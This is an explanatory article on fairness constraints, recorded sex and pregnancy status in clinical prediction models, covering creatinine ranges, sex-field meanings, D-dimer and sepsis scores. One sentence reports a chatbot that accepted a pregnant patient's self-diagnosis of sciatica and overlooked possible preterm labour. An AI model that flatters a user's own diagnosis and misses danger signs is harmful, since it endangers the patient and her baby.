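# Sex, pregnancy status and fairness constraints in medical prediction models

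## Why fairness rules and medicine disagree about sex and pregnancy

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that turns a patient's data into a risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation. These models range from scores a doctor can add up on paper to large neural networks, including chatbots that answer medical questions. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, which studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people, have proposed formal rules for all of them. The simplest rule bars a model from using sex or anything that reveals it. But doctors routinely use sex and pregnancy status to interpret a test, choose a drug or judge who is at risk. Anyone who builds or approves a clinical prediction model has to choose between the two approaches or find a way to combine them.

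Suppose a 31-year-old woman is 26 weeks pregnant and has a serum creatinine of 80 micromoles per litre. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level suggests poor kidney function. A model that screens blood results for kidney trouble compares her result with the range for women who are not pregnant, 45 to 90, and labels it normal, because its designers gave it no input for pregnancy.

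The answer is wrong. Wiles, Bramham and colleagues (2019), in *Serum creatinine in pregnancy*, pooled 49 studies and concluded that the upper limit of normal in pregnancy is 77 µmol/L. Skinner, Birnie and colleagues (2025), in *Defining normal serum creatinine in pregnancy*, followed 476 pregnant women at a UK hospital and found lower limits of 67 in the first trimester, 63 in the second and 66 in the third.

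The limits drop because pregnancy increases blood flow through the kidneys and raises filtration by about half, so creatinine falls. Marxer, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in serum creatinine during and after pregnancy*, traced the fall in UK general practice records covering 14,401 pregnancies. Among women with normal kidney function, the median began at about 63, dropped by 14 within the first 15 weeks, and stayed at that level until about week 30. A typical woman at 26 weeks therefore has a creatinine near 49, and the patient with 80 is more than 50% above that.

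Mistakes of this kind occur in ordinary care, with or without software. Laboratories often print the non-pregnant range on a pregnant woman's results, according to *Reference Intervals for Common Biochemistry and Hematology Parameters in Early Pregnancy*, which can also lead to needless further tests for a woman whose values are normal for pregnancy. *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) includes pregnancy and breastfeeding status in a checklist of facts that, if missing from a question, can make a chatbot's answer unsafe. A chatbot can still answer unsafely when the question includes this information. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a chatbot asked about sciatica in pregnancy accepted the patient's own diagnosis and overlooked the possibility that the back pain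 was preterm labour.

### From a predicted risk to a decision

Many clinical prediction models output only a risk, such as a 12% chance that a patient will have a heart attack over the next ten years. Someone must then set the decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a clinician tests or treats. A clinician would treat this patient if the threshold were 10% but not if it were 15%. The choice of threshold reflects how much unnecessary treatment is tolerable. Of ten patients whose risk is exactly 10%, on average nine would stay well without treatment, so a clinician who treats all ten accepts nine unnecessary treatments in order to treat the one who would have had a heart attack.

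Two rates describe how a model performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, and a cut-off on a single blood result behaves in the same way. In the cohort that Skinner and colleagues followed, twelve women developed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Five women had a creatinine above 77, and two of those five had pre-eclampsia. The lower, trimester-specific limits picked out 33 women, four of them with pre-eclampsia. Treated as a test for pre-eclampsia, the lower limits would double sensitivity, from two in twelve to four in twelve, and raise the number of false positives from three to 29. (No doctor diagnoses pre-eclampsia from creatinine alone, and the numbers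 are tiny. The arithmetic is the point.)

An error in predicted risk matters most for patients near the treatment threshold, because care changes only there. If the threshold is 10% and a model predicts an 8% risk for a woman whose true risk is 12%, she does not get the treatment. The same four-point error would not affect treatment for a patient whose true risk is 50%.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

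Sex, like race, is a protected attribute, meaning that law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on it. Much of the confusion about protected attributes in medicine comes from the word "proxy", which people use for two relationships that run in opposite directions.

Pregnancy status is a proxy for sex. With few exceptions, patients recorded as pregnant are also recorded as female, though "not pregnant" is much less informative about sex. Height and haemoglobin level are weaker proxies.

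Sex is also itself a proxy, often for biology that nobody measured. Outside pregnancy, for example, doctors use a formula to estimate the kidneys' filtration rate from creatinine. People with more muscle make more creatinine, and the formula uses age and sex to allow for that. For a 31-year-old with a creatinine of 80 µmol/L, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, which Marxer and colleagues used, gives about 85 for a woman and about 113 for a man (in millilitres per minute, for a standard body size). On the usual scale 90 or more is normal, so the same blood result is classed as mildly reduced kidney function in the woman and normal in the man. The equation contains no measure of muscle, so it makes the wrong allowance for a very muscular woman or a very slight man.

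Both relationships apply to the patient at 26 weeks. Her recorded sex enters the equation as a guess at her muscle mass, while her pregnancy has changed the filtration itself. Skinner and colleagues note that the equations have not been validated in pregnancy. A rule that strips out everything connected with sex removes both facts, though they need different remedies. Better measurement could replace the guess about muscle. *Maternal kidney adaptation and function in pregnancy* mentions cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Pregnancy is not a stand-in for another variable here, because it directly causes the change in filtration.

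### The fairness constraints

A fairness constraint is a formal requirement on a model's inputs, training or outputs, meant to prevent unfair treatment of a group. In the formulas below, A is the patient's sex and X is the rest of the patient's data. R is the predicted risk. Y is 1 if the patient has the condition or will develop it, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the model flags the patient because the predicted risk is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise. P(D = 1 | A = female) is the probability that the model flags a patient, given that the patient is female.

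Fairness through unawareness requires that the model not receive the protected attribute when it makes a prediction:

R = f(X), with A left out of X.

Models that meet this requirement for sex are called sex-blind, and models that take sex as an input are called sex-aware. A stricter form of the requirement also removes proxies for sex, and pregnancy status would be among the first removed.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag women and men at equal rates:

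P(D = 1 | A = female) = P(D = 1 | A = male).

This constrains only the rate of flags, regardless of how common the condition is in each group, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*.

Equal opportunity looks only at patients who have the condition and requires equal sensitivity:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = female) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = male).

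Equalised odds adds the same demand for patients who do not have the condition, so that false positive rates match as well:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = female) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = male).

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Calibration within groups requires that agreement separately for each sex, so that among women with a predicted risk of 20%, 20 in 100 have the condition, and likewise among men:

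P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = female) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = male) = r, for every value of r.

Counterfactual fairness concerns one patient at a time. It requires that the prediction stay the same had the patient's sex been different:

R(A set to female) = R(A set to male), for the same patient.

In its causal form, variables that sex influences, such as muscle mass, change along with sex. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, discuss a simpler form in which every other variable stays the same, and call the resulting comparison patient a "phantom". For the woman at 26 weeks, the phantom would be a pregnant man.

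The constraints can conflict. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men arrive with chest pain, and 50 of the women and 100 of the men are having a heart attack. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both sexes satisfies equalised odds. It flags 140 women, 45 of whom are having a heart attack, and 180 men, 90 of whom are. The model violates demographic parity because it flags a larger share of men than of women. A flag also means a different level of risk for each sex, since half of the flagged men are having a heart attack, compared with about a third of the flagged women.

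Developers can enforce such constraints by dropping inputs, by adjusting the outputs, or during training. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) took the last approach. Across 25 combinations of dataset, clinical outcome and protected attribute, it trained models with penalties of varying size for violating a constraint. There is no agreed way to choose among the constraints. Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice may depend on perspective, since a patient may care most about how a model treats individuals while a hospital's managers may care more about results across groups.

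### Where the rules came from

Lawyers and computer scientists developed most fairness rules for decisions outside medicine. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred US employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 extended Title VII's ban on sex discrimination to cover pregnancy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Employers and lenders had long turned away women who could have done the job or repaid the loan. In nearly all such decisions, sex was irrelevant to what they needed to know, so ignoring it was an obvious remedy.

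Chen and colleagues divide the harms into two legal categories. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, and it can arise when an algorithm takes the protected attribute as an input. Disparate impact is unintentional and produces worse results for one group. Unawareness, which means leaving the attribute out, addresses the first but does little about the second. For example, COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, does not take race as an input. Yet among defendants who did not reoffend, it gave Black defendants a medium or high risk score about twice as often as white defendants. Other inputs can carry much of the same information as the one left out. Cases like this led researchers towards constraints on a model's results, such as equalised odds.

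### The two starting positions

People who want to exclude sex from medical models worry that the models will learn bias from past care. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu et al., 2025) cites research reporting that the perception of cardiovascular disease as a "man's disease" has led doctors to under-diagnose and under-treat it in women, and that women are less likely than men to receive diagnostic tests. A model trained on those records will find fewer diagnoses among women and may conclude that women have less disease than men with the same symptoms. If it then recommends fewer tests for women, doctors will find fewer cases, and the next set of records will appear to confirm the pattern. A model without sex as an input cannot directly lower its estimates for women. Excluding sex is also easy to audit, since an inspector need only read the list of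 inputs, at least where the proxies for sex are few and obvious.

Those who want to keep sex as a model input argue that some patients' care depends on it. Agmon, Gillis and colleagues, in *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, acknowledge that others have proposed removing the attribute to deal with bias, but hold that in healthcare it "can and should be used" for diagnosis and prescribing. One of their examples is the sleeping drug zolpidem, which women clear more slowly than men, so a woman may still be unfit to drive the next day. They used sex to compensate for limited data on women, training a language component on clinical trial abstracts and giving more weight to trials that had enrolled more women. The component's score for recognising which diseases tend to occur together in female patients rose from 0.81 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues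 take a similar view of the inputs, but want developers to reconsider the list of sensitive variables for each application.

Each side can accept the other's facts. Agmon and colleagues used records from Maccabi, an Israeli health provider, in which 4.5% of women and 9% of men have a diagnosis of coronary heart disease. A sex-aware model trained on those records could learn that women have about half the risk that men do. Women may really have less heart disease, and doctors may also have missed some cases in women. The two percentages alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

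## Establishing what the recorded sex variable measures

Any comparison of women and men in health records, such as the two rates of heart disease at Maccabi, relies on a field that usually holds M or F. The entry may be decades old and may have been made for a billing form. A developer first has to find out what the field records, because a model fitted to one meaning can predict poorly when a clinician fills in the field with another meaning in mind.

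### What one field can hold

*Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022), a paper on medical machine learning, lists four things that a recorded sex field may hold. Sex assigned at birth is what a doctor or midwife decided after looking at the newborn's genitals. Legal sex is the entry on a document such as a passport, driving licence or health card, and one person's documents can differ. Administrative gender is the sex or gender the hospital uses for billing and other paperwork. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither.

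For most people all four agree, so a single field causes no trouble. They may differ for a transgender person, whose gender identity does not match the sex assigned at birth. Older record systems had only one field, and many transgender patients may have changed it so that staff would treat them with respect. Whether they could change it depended on local rules, which changed over time. An F recorded in 2012 may therefore not mean quite the same thing as an F recorded at the same hospital in 2024.

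### What the letter stands in for

The developer also needs to know why the model uses the recorded sex variable. The US National Academies define sex as a cluster of traits that includes genitals, gonads, chromosomes and hormones (Baker, Compton and colleagues, 2022, *Will clinical standards not be part of the choir?*). A clinical prediction model usually needs only one of these traits, or something that sex influences, such as muscle mass, or a fact about the patient's life.

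| What the model needs | Example | Patients for whom M or F misleads | More direct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organ | Inviting patients to cervical screening | A transgender man who has a cervix and an M in his record | A list of the patient's organs |
| A hormone level | Estimating a risk that depends on oestrogen | A woman after menopause | A blood test, menopausal status, prescriptions |
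| Muscle mass | Estimating kidney function from creatinine | A very muscular woman or a very slight man | A blood marker that depends less on muscle |
| Body size | Judging whether a heart is enlarged on a scan | A tall woman or a short man | Height and weight |
| Social circumstances | Predicting who will miss appointments | A father who is his children's main carer | Asking the patient |

Albert and Delano use the term "sex obsession" for the habit of treating recorded sex, usually sex assigned at birth, as the basic fact about a body and therefore the variable most worth having. One of their examples is menopause. A woman of 30 and a woman of 65 both have F in their records, and their anatomy at birth was alike, but the older woman has much less oestrogen. A model that uses F in place of an oestrogen level will be wrong about at least one of them. Neither woman is transgender or intersex,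 so the problem is not limited to small groups of patients. Adding age helps because the model can then learn that oestrogen falls at around 50, but it does not help with a woman whose ovaries were removed at 38.

Their second term, "sex confusion", means failing to work out what the sex field represents in a particular dataset. They found it more often than sex obsession. None of the machine learning papers they found on health records discussed how the sex data were collected, and only a few mentioned that the variable had just two values.

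"Sex/gender slippage" means treating sex and gender as interchangeable. One team used Spanish hospital records to compare the management of COVID-19 in male and female patients. It seems to have taken sex from the demographic field, yet it attributed some of the differences to women's heavier childcare duties. That explanation may be right, but the field does not record who looks after children. Another team, using records from Vanderbilt, an American medical centre, reported in 2017 that "gender" helped to predict suicide attempts. Vanderbilt began collecting gender identity only that year, so the variable was very probably the old sex field. Transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide, which a model built on that field could not detect.

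### How often medical calculators mix sex and gender

Albert and Delano chose their examples and did not count errors across a defined set of tools. In *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) did examine a defined set. In May 2025 they screened 821 tools on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators that millions of clinicians use. Of these, 84 asked for sex or gender, 69 under the label "sex" and 15 under "gender". The only options were male and female in 83 of the 84 tools, and man and woman in the other.

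Two reviewers independently checked each tool and counted it as mixing sex and gender if its label did not match its options. Of the 16 tools that mixed them, 15 asked for "gender" but offered male and female, and one asked for "sex" but offered man and woman. The 16 include the American Diabetes Association's risk calculator, a calculator for setting a ventilator, and STOP-BANG, which screens for sleep apnoea. The ventilator calculator asks for gender, but the right volume of air depends on lung size, which gender identity does not affect.

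A wrong label may do little harm by itself, since most clinicians will enter the same letter under "gender: male/female" as under "sex: male/female". A harder problem is that most of the studies behind the tools took the variable from health records, and its meaning there is now hard to check. Deb and colleagues obtained the original study for 76 of the 84 tools, and 70 of those studies explicitly reported sex or gender. Researchers took the variable from health records in 55 of the 70 and asked the patients in 13, while two studies did not report the method. The studies also mixed sex and gender slightly more often than the website did, in 18 of 70 cases. For instance, the study behind the ORBIT score, which predicts bleeding in patients on blood thinners, called the variable gender, while the MDCalc version passed the reviewers' check.

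The count of 16 is a poor guide to how many tools have a problem, because a tool passes the check if it asks for "sex" and offers male and female, even when it is unclear whether it means sex assigned at birth or the letter on a health card. Deb and colleagues did not test whether the mixing changed any tool's output, a clinician's decision or a patient's health. They did rate how much each tool could matter in practice, rating 28 of the 84 as high and 43 as medium.

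### Transgender and intersex patients

The kidney equation from the previous section shows roughly how large the error can be for one patient. Suppose a 31-year-old transgender man, who is not pregnant, has a creatinine of 80 µmol/L and an F in his record. If he changes the F to an M, his estimate rises from 85 to 113, from mildly reduced to normal, although his kidneys have not changed. Testosterone treatment usually adds muscle, so the better estimate may lie between the two, depending on how long he has taken it.

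A wrong letter can also cause a patient to miss a test. HL7, an international body that sets standards for exchanging clinical data between computer systems, gives the example of a transgender woman who relies on screening reminders. She may miss breast cancer screening if her record says M, or prostate screening if it says F. Some patients have to switch the sex on their insurance to get a procedure covered, and pharmacies may switch it for a prescription and then switch it back. Each switch can trigger many irrelevant warnings, and clinicians who see too many start to ignore them.

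Intersex people have chromosomes, gonads or anatomy that do not fit the usual pattern for either sex, but many are recorded simply as M or F. For example, a woman with complete androgen insensitivity has XY chromosomes and a body that does not respond to testosterone. She typically grows up as a girl and has an F in her record, but she has no womb or cervix. A model that uses F to mean "has a cervix" will keep selecting her for cervical screening for decades.

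Estimates of how many patients this concerns vary widely. Baker and colleagues put transgender and intersex people together at about 2.1% of the US population, or nearly seven million, while Albert and Delano cite estimates of between 1.7% and 4% for intersex people alone. Baker and colleagues note that such figures depend greatly on how they are measured. There is less evidence on how often the errors change care, and HL7 gives examples without counts.

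A model cannot make good use of a third option in the drop-down menu for sex if few patients in its training data had that option. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records, 1% of the patients are transgender, and 5% of all patients develop the condition. We would expect about five cases among the transgender patients, which is far too few to estimate their risk. Deb and colleagues warn that extra categories without enough patients may add uncertainty without improving accuracy.

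Albert and Delano describe a model for predicting HIV infection, built to find patients who might benefit from PrEP, a medicine that lowers the risk of infection. Male sex was one of the model's six most predictive inputs, and the model identified none of the infections among patients recorded as female. Its developers could not check its sensitivity by gender identity because too few transgender patients had received a diagnosis. They suggested that a model for women might suit transgender women better. However, some transgender women have M in their records and others have F, so the same model would treat two women with similar risks quite differently. An earlier team built an HIV model without a binary sex variable, using data from a clinic that specialises in LGBTQ patients. The team extracted 168 variables, but it is unclear which of them contributed most to the model's predictions.

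### Organ inventories and direct measurement

HL7 recommends that software that advises clinicians rely on specific, relevant facts about the patient rather than a sex category. For organs, the software would use an organ inventory, a list in the record of which organs the patient has. A prostate screening reminder could then go to everyone with a prostate, including transgender women who have one, whatever sex their records list. It would skip men whose prostates have been removed.

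The organ inventory is often missing. Patients may decline to answer or be unconscious, busy staff forget to ask, and records arrive from other hospitals whose systems have no place for an inventory. HL7 accepts that clinicians will often have to work without one. Developers therefore have to decide what a blank means. Software that treats a blank as "no prostate" would stop inviting most of the men who need the test. An inventory also doesn't help a model that uses sex as a proxy for muscle mass.

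Direct measurement is furthest along for kidney function. When creatinine is raised, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation gives a woman an estimate about 25% lower than that of a man of the same age with the same result. The gap is about 7% in the group's 2012 equation based on cystatin C, which depends less on muscle than creatinine does. In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR without the Inclusion of Race and Sex* (2023), Pottel, Björk and colleagues present an equation with no sex term, which they found more accurate than the commonly used equations in cohorts from Europe, the United States and Africa. This is what one would expect if sex had mostly been a substitute for muscle.

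With that equation, the transgender man's estimate would stay the same when he changed the sex in his record. But cystatin C costs more to test than creatinine, and many laboratories do not run the test routinely. Inflammation, steroid treatment and thyroid disease can all alter the level, so the equation makes errors for a different set of patients. Old records mostly contain creatinine results, so developers who train models on them will often have no cystatin C values to use.

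The same obstacle applies to hormone levels and muscle mass. Deb and colleagues argue that a model should include such variables only once hospitals routinely collect them in a standard form and someone has shown that they improve prediction. Until then, recorded sex may be the best available proxy for them. Despite their criticism, Albert and Delano warn researchers not to assume either that sex and gender matter or that they are irrelevant.

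### A sex category for each purpose

HL7 also offers a compromise, the "sex parameter for clinical use", for cases where the specific fact is missing or existing software requires a category. A clinician or a system can set this category separately for each purpose, such as one laboratory order or one referral. The value can be male-typical, female-typical or "specified", which means that neither typical pattern can be assumed. The parameter came out of the Gender Harmony project, which HL7 began in 2019 to improve how record systems handle sex and gender.

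Suppose the transgender man in the earlier example is now several years into testosterone treatment. A clinician ordering his creatinine test might set the parameter to male-typical, because his muscle mass is probably closer to a typical man's. For cervical screening, the clinician would set it to female-typical. For his record as a whole, HL7 advises "specified". Anyone who sees that value should use a default that is safe for both sexes, discuss the options with him, or read the notes before treating. UCSDI5 Sandbox's *Sex Parameters for Clinical Use*, an unofficial draft of technical guidance for US systems, shows how software could attach the parameter to either the patient or a single laboratory result, using an estimated filtration rate as the example.

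Recording a separate sex value for each clinical use means that one letter no longer has to serve every purpose, but each value is still a guess about the patient's body. A very slight man will still get the male-typical range unless someone notices his size. Clinicians also have to choose a value every time. HL7 lets systems fill it in automatically from the patient's overall entry, which saves effort but can leave one entry serving every purpose again.

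Developers fitted most existing prediction models to an old M or F field, so the weight a model gives to "female" reflects the average patient with an F in those records. Entering a better-chosen value may well improve the prediction for a particular patient, but only testing can show whether it does.

### What US record systems must hold

Developers in the United States cannot count on finding any of these finer fields. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software and maintains a core list of data that systems should be able to exchange. ONC revised the list in June 2025 to comply with Executive Order 14168, under which the federal government recognises only two sexes (*USCDI Version 3.1*, 2025). The revision removed gender identity and sexual orientation, kept pregnancy status as a separate item, and required systems to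 support two values for sex, female and male.

The revised list defines sex as "documentation of a specific instance of sex", so a developer cannot tell from the definition whether a value came from a birth record, a passport or a receptionist. ONC's *Sex* entry in version 6 of the list, also from 2025, has the same definition and the same two values, although commenters had asked for options such as X and intersex.

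ONC's *§170.315(a)(5) Patient demographics and observations* still requires certified software to let users record sex, gender identity, pronouns and the sex parameter for clinical use. But in March 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency announced that it would not enforce its certification rules against systems that lack fields for gender identity and sexual orientation. Under ONC's current certification guidance, developers need to show only that their software can record female or male, not the sex parameter or gender identity.

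In December 2025 the agency proposed deleting those fields from the rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The contents list of ONC's proposal includes a section on patient demographics, but that of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), does not. This suggests the agency has left the wording unchanged for now, so the fields may remain in the rule even though no software company has to provide them.

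The same final rule also ends a requirement that certified record software display facts about a predictive model, including its training data, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. So a hospital that buys a model will probably have to ask the developer which sex field it used.

Hospitals can still collect better data. The National Academies recommend asking patients two questions, one about sex assigned at birth and one about current gender, and asking about particular traits only where they matter for care. Baker and colleagues note that the supporting research comes mostly from surveys, though the Academies found no evidence that the questions work less well in clinics. Researchers have not yet agreed on a method for intersex traits, and the Academies listed three promising ones and called for studies to compare them.

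### Questions to answer before going on

How much scrutiny these questions deserve depends on how the model will be used. Albert and Delano ask for the least when researchers only analyze past data, more when clinicians can overrule the output, and the most when the algorithm makes the final decision.

1. Which field did the training data come from, and who filled it in? A developer should ask someone who has worked with those records, since the column name is often uninformative. If nobody knows, the developer should report that as a limitation of the model.

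2. Did the meaning change during the period that the data cover? A hospital may have added a gender identity field or changed its rules on amending records. A comparison of the data before and after that date may show whether the change matters.

3. What does the model need the letter for? The answer should be something like "muscle mass" or "has a cervix". If the developer cannot name anything, sex may be picking up differences in how doctors treat women and men.

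4. Do the records contain that fact directly, and for how many patients? An organ inventory that covers nearly everyone can replace sex in a screening model. One that covers a tenth of patients cannot, especially if staff mostly fill it in for transgender patients.

5. Will the value at the bedside mean the same as the value in the training data? A model trained on a billing field may end up in a calculator where a clinician types in whatever seems right for the patient.

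6. For how many patients do the recorded sex and the needed fact disagree, and how well does the model do for them? With very few such patients, the developer cannot give a reliable figure and should say so.

7. What happens when the value is missing, has changed since the last visit, or conflicts with the rest of the record? Some conflicts are genuine. A transgender man with an M in his record can be pregnant, and software that asks about pregnancy only when it finds an F will never ask him.

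## Deciding when a model needs to know that a patient is pregnant

Nearly every medical record contains the patient's sex, and the entry rarely changes. Pregnancy lasts about nine months and may go unrecorded for weeks after it begins. In a country with a birth rate like that of the United States, roughly 4% of women aged 15 to 44 are pregnant at any one time. A developer who wants to use pregnancy status therefore has data on few pregnant patients, many missing entries, and a value that soon goes out of date.

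Recorded sex cannot make up for a missing pregnancy status. A model that uses sex but not pregnancy status gives a pregnant woman roughly the estimate that suits a non-pregnant woman, because most women in its training data were not pregnant. A yes-or-no pregnancy field may not be enough either, because a woman's blood and circulation at 8 weeks differ from those at 38. These errors are easy to overlook. If 1% of the patients in a test set are pregnant, a model that is wrong about all of them loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy.

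### Creatinine and missed kidney injury

A fixed reference range gave the wrong answer for the woman at 26 weeks with a creatinine of 80 µmol/L. Hospital alerts for acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, usually compare a new result with the patient's own earlier ones. The National Health Service in England made an alert system of this kind compulsory in 2014, according to *Distinguishing AKI from CKD*. The English system uses criteria from KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines. Under these criteria, listed in *Acute Kidney Injury in Pregnancies Complicated With Preeclampsia or HELLP Syndrome*, a patient has an acute injury if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL (about 27 µmol/L) within 48 hours or to 1.5 times the baseline within seven days, or if urine output stays low for six hours.

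Comparing a woman's creatinine with her own baseline does not help if the baseline predates the pregnancy. Suppose this patient's creatinine was 63 before she conceived, close to the median that Marxer and colleagues found. Her current 80 is 1.27 times that, so the alert does not fire. It would fire if the baseline were 49, the typical level at her stage of pregnancy, because 80 is 1.63 times that. With the old baseline, her creatinine would have to reach about 95, nearly double the typical level, to trigger the alert.

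*The Hypertensive Disorders of Pregnancy* points out that creatinine is not part of the routine tests in a healthy pregnancy, so there is often no baseline. A result from early pregnancy can also mislead, because creatinine may start to fall in the sixth week. *Association between pregnancy-related changes in serum creatinine and preeclampsia diagnosis* warns that a sample believed to come from week 5 may really come from week 7.

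Creatinine limits specific to the week of pregnancy avoid the need for a baseline. *Serum creatinine and estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) in early pregnancy* compared 2,259 healthy pregnant women in Sri Lanka with 2,012 non-pregnant women from the same area. The upper limit of normal for creatinine was 89 µmol/L outside pregnancy, 72.4 at 4 to 7 weeks and 63.6 at 24 to 27 weeks. Developers can also use a separate eGFR formula for pregnant patients. The formula in *Development of a formula for estimated glomerular filtration rate in pregnant women* is based on creatinine ranges that were within about 5%, on average, of values from some 244,000 Canadian pregnancies.

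The model's errors harm women with unnoticed kidney injury and their babies. Acute kidney injury occurs in about 2% of pregnancies, and *Cardiovascular and Renal Outcomes Following Acute Kidney Injury in Pregnancy* cites links to stillbirth, preterm birth and later kidney failure. *Assessment of point-of-care creatinine testing in pregnancy* gives estimates of 4% to 26% for low- and middle-income countries and suggests that the standard criteria may lead doctors to miss cases or find them late.

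Nobody has validated a definition of kidney injury for pregnancy, and giving a model pregnancy status as an input cannot solve this problem. If a developer uses the KDIGO criteria with pre-pregnancy baselines to decide which past patients had kidney injury, the training data will label many injured pregnant women as healthy. A model trained on those labels, with pregnancy status as an input, could learn that pregnant women seldom have kidney injury and warn about them even less often.

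### D-dimer and unnecessary scans

With D-dimer, the error is in the opposite direction. Doctors use this test, which measures a fragment released when the body breaks down a blood clot, mainly to rule out a clot in the lungs. If a patient with few worrying signs has a level below 0.5 mg/L, they usually skip the scan. But the level rises during a healthy pregnancy, and among the 714 healthy Danish women in *Large D-Dimer Fluctuation in Normal Pregnancy*, practically none was below 0.5 after week 25. *Strategies to Reduce Advanced Imaging in Antenatal Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostics* covers pregnant patients with a suspected lung clot. Among those who had the test, 63.7% were below 0.5 in the first trimester, 28.7% in the second and 1.9% in the third.

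A model that applies a D-dimer threshold of 0.5 to everyone would send 98 of every 100 women it assesses in the third trimester for a scan. Yet doctors find a lung clot in 5% or fewer of the pregnant women they investigate, compared with 15% to 20% of other women, according to *Predictive value of D-dimer and analysis of risk factors in pregnant women*. Healthy women would wait for hours, and they and their fetuses would be exposed to radiation. Ignoring the possibility of a clot would be worse, because lung clots are about ten times as common in pregnant women as in other women of the same age.

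The pregnancy-adapted YEARS rule is a compromise that raises the D-dimer threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 mg/L only if a woman has no signs of a clot in the leg, is not coughing up blood, and a lung clot is not the most likely diagnosis. *Acute management of massive pulmonary embolism in pregnancy* describes a study of the rule in 498 women. Among those in whom it ruled out a lung clot without a scan, one developed a leg clot within three months and none developed a lung clot. The rule helps less late in pregnancy. Only 30% of the third-trimester D-dimer results in the imaging study were below 1.0 mg/L, so most of those women would still need a scan.

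Data from healthy women aren't enough to justify raising the threshold further, because they show only how many false alarms a threshold would cause. To find out how many clots it would miss, researchers have to follow women with symptoms, as the YEARS study did. The Danish study suggests that avoiding false positives just before delivery would take a threshold as high as 2.0, and *The Utilization and Interpretation of Cardiac Biomarkers During Pregnancy* gives upper limits of normal of 0.95, 1.29 and 1.7 for the three trimesters. Another problem is that laboratories' methods agree best around 0.5, so a result of 1.7 at one hospital may not match a 1.7 at another.

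Developers may also struggle to learn a threshold from hospital records, which can be least complete for the women whose D-dimer results are hardest to interpret. In the imaging study, 15.1% of first-trimester patients and 40.7% of third-trimester patients had no D-dimer test, probably because their doctors expected a useless result.

### Vital signs and sepsis scores

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Hospitals screen for it using scores based on simple measurements. *Factors Associated With Elevated Sepsis in Obstetrics Scores Among Antenatal Women* explains that pregnancy raises the heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. All three also rise in sepsis. *A Retrospective Study of the Proportion of Women* reports that normal values also shift with the week of pregnancy.

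The quick SOFA score (qSOFA) gives one point for each of three signs, and two points mark a patient as high-risk. The table compares the qSOFA cut-offs in *Antibiotic Considerations in the Treatment of Maternal Sepsis* with those of an obstetric version in *Understanding maternal sepsis risk factors and bacterial etiology*. The example patient is a fictional woman who is 34 weeks pregnant and has a urinary infection.

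| Sign | General qSOFA | Obstetric version | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 or more | 25 or more | 23 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 100 or less | Below 90 | 96 |
| Mental state | Altered | Not fully alert | Alert |
| Her score | 2 (high risk) | 0 | |

A model that uses the general cut-offs would flag her for urgent treatment, and if it does this often, many women get drugs they do not need. Missed cases are also a danger, because the normal changes of pregnancy can hide the start of sepsis (*Sepsis scoring systems and use of the Sepsis six care bundle*). *Sepsis in Pregnancy* reports that the studies behind an older set of general criteria excluded pregnant patients, and that guidelines from before 2012 identified fewer than two-thirds of maternal sepsis cases in later reviews.

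It is unclear how much the obstetric versions improve on the general ones. *Comparison of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), Quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* tested four scores on high-risk obstetric patients and reported the AUC of each, which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. The quick score had an AUC of 0.76 in its general version and 0.79 in its obstetric one. The full SOFA score, which needs blood tests, did slightly better in its general version, at 0.97 against 0.93. The study did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The AUC also measures only ranking, so it gives little guidance on whether a particular cut-off flags too many healthy women.

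Even an imperfect score may be better than none. *The golden hour of sepsis* reviewed maternal deaths from sepsis in Suriname, where staff had not used a structured score. They missed the early signs in nine women, who died on the ward without adequate monitoring or treatment.

### A sepsis dosing policy applied to pregnant patients

Some sepsis models recommend doses as well as flagging patients. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a published model of this kind to see how it handled pregnant patients. The model suggests how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give people in intensive care. Its original developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Each four-hour block of a patient's stay was one situation,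 described by 47 features. Rewards ranged from −10 to +10 depending on organ failure and blood lactate, with a final +15 if the patient survived 90 days and −15 otherwise.

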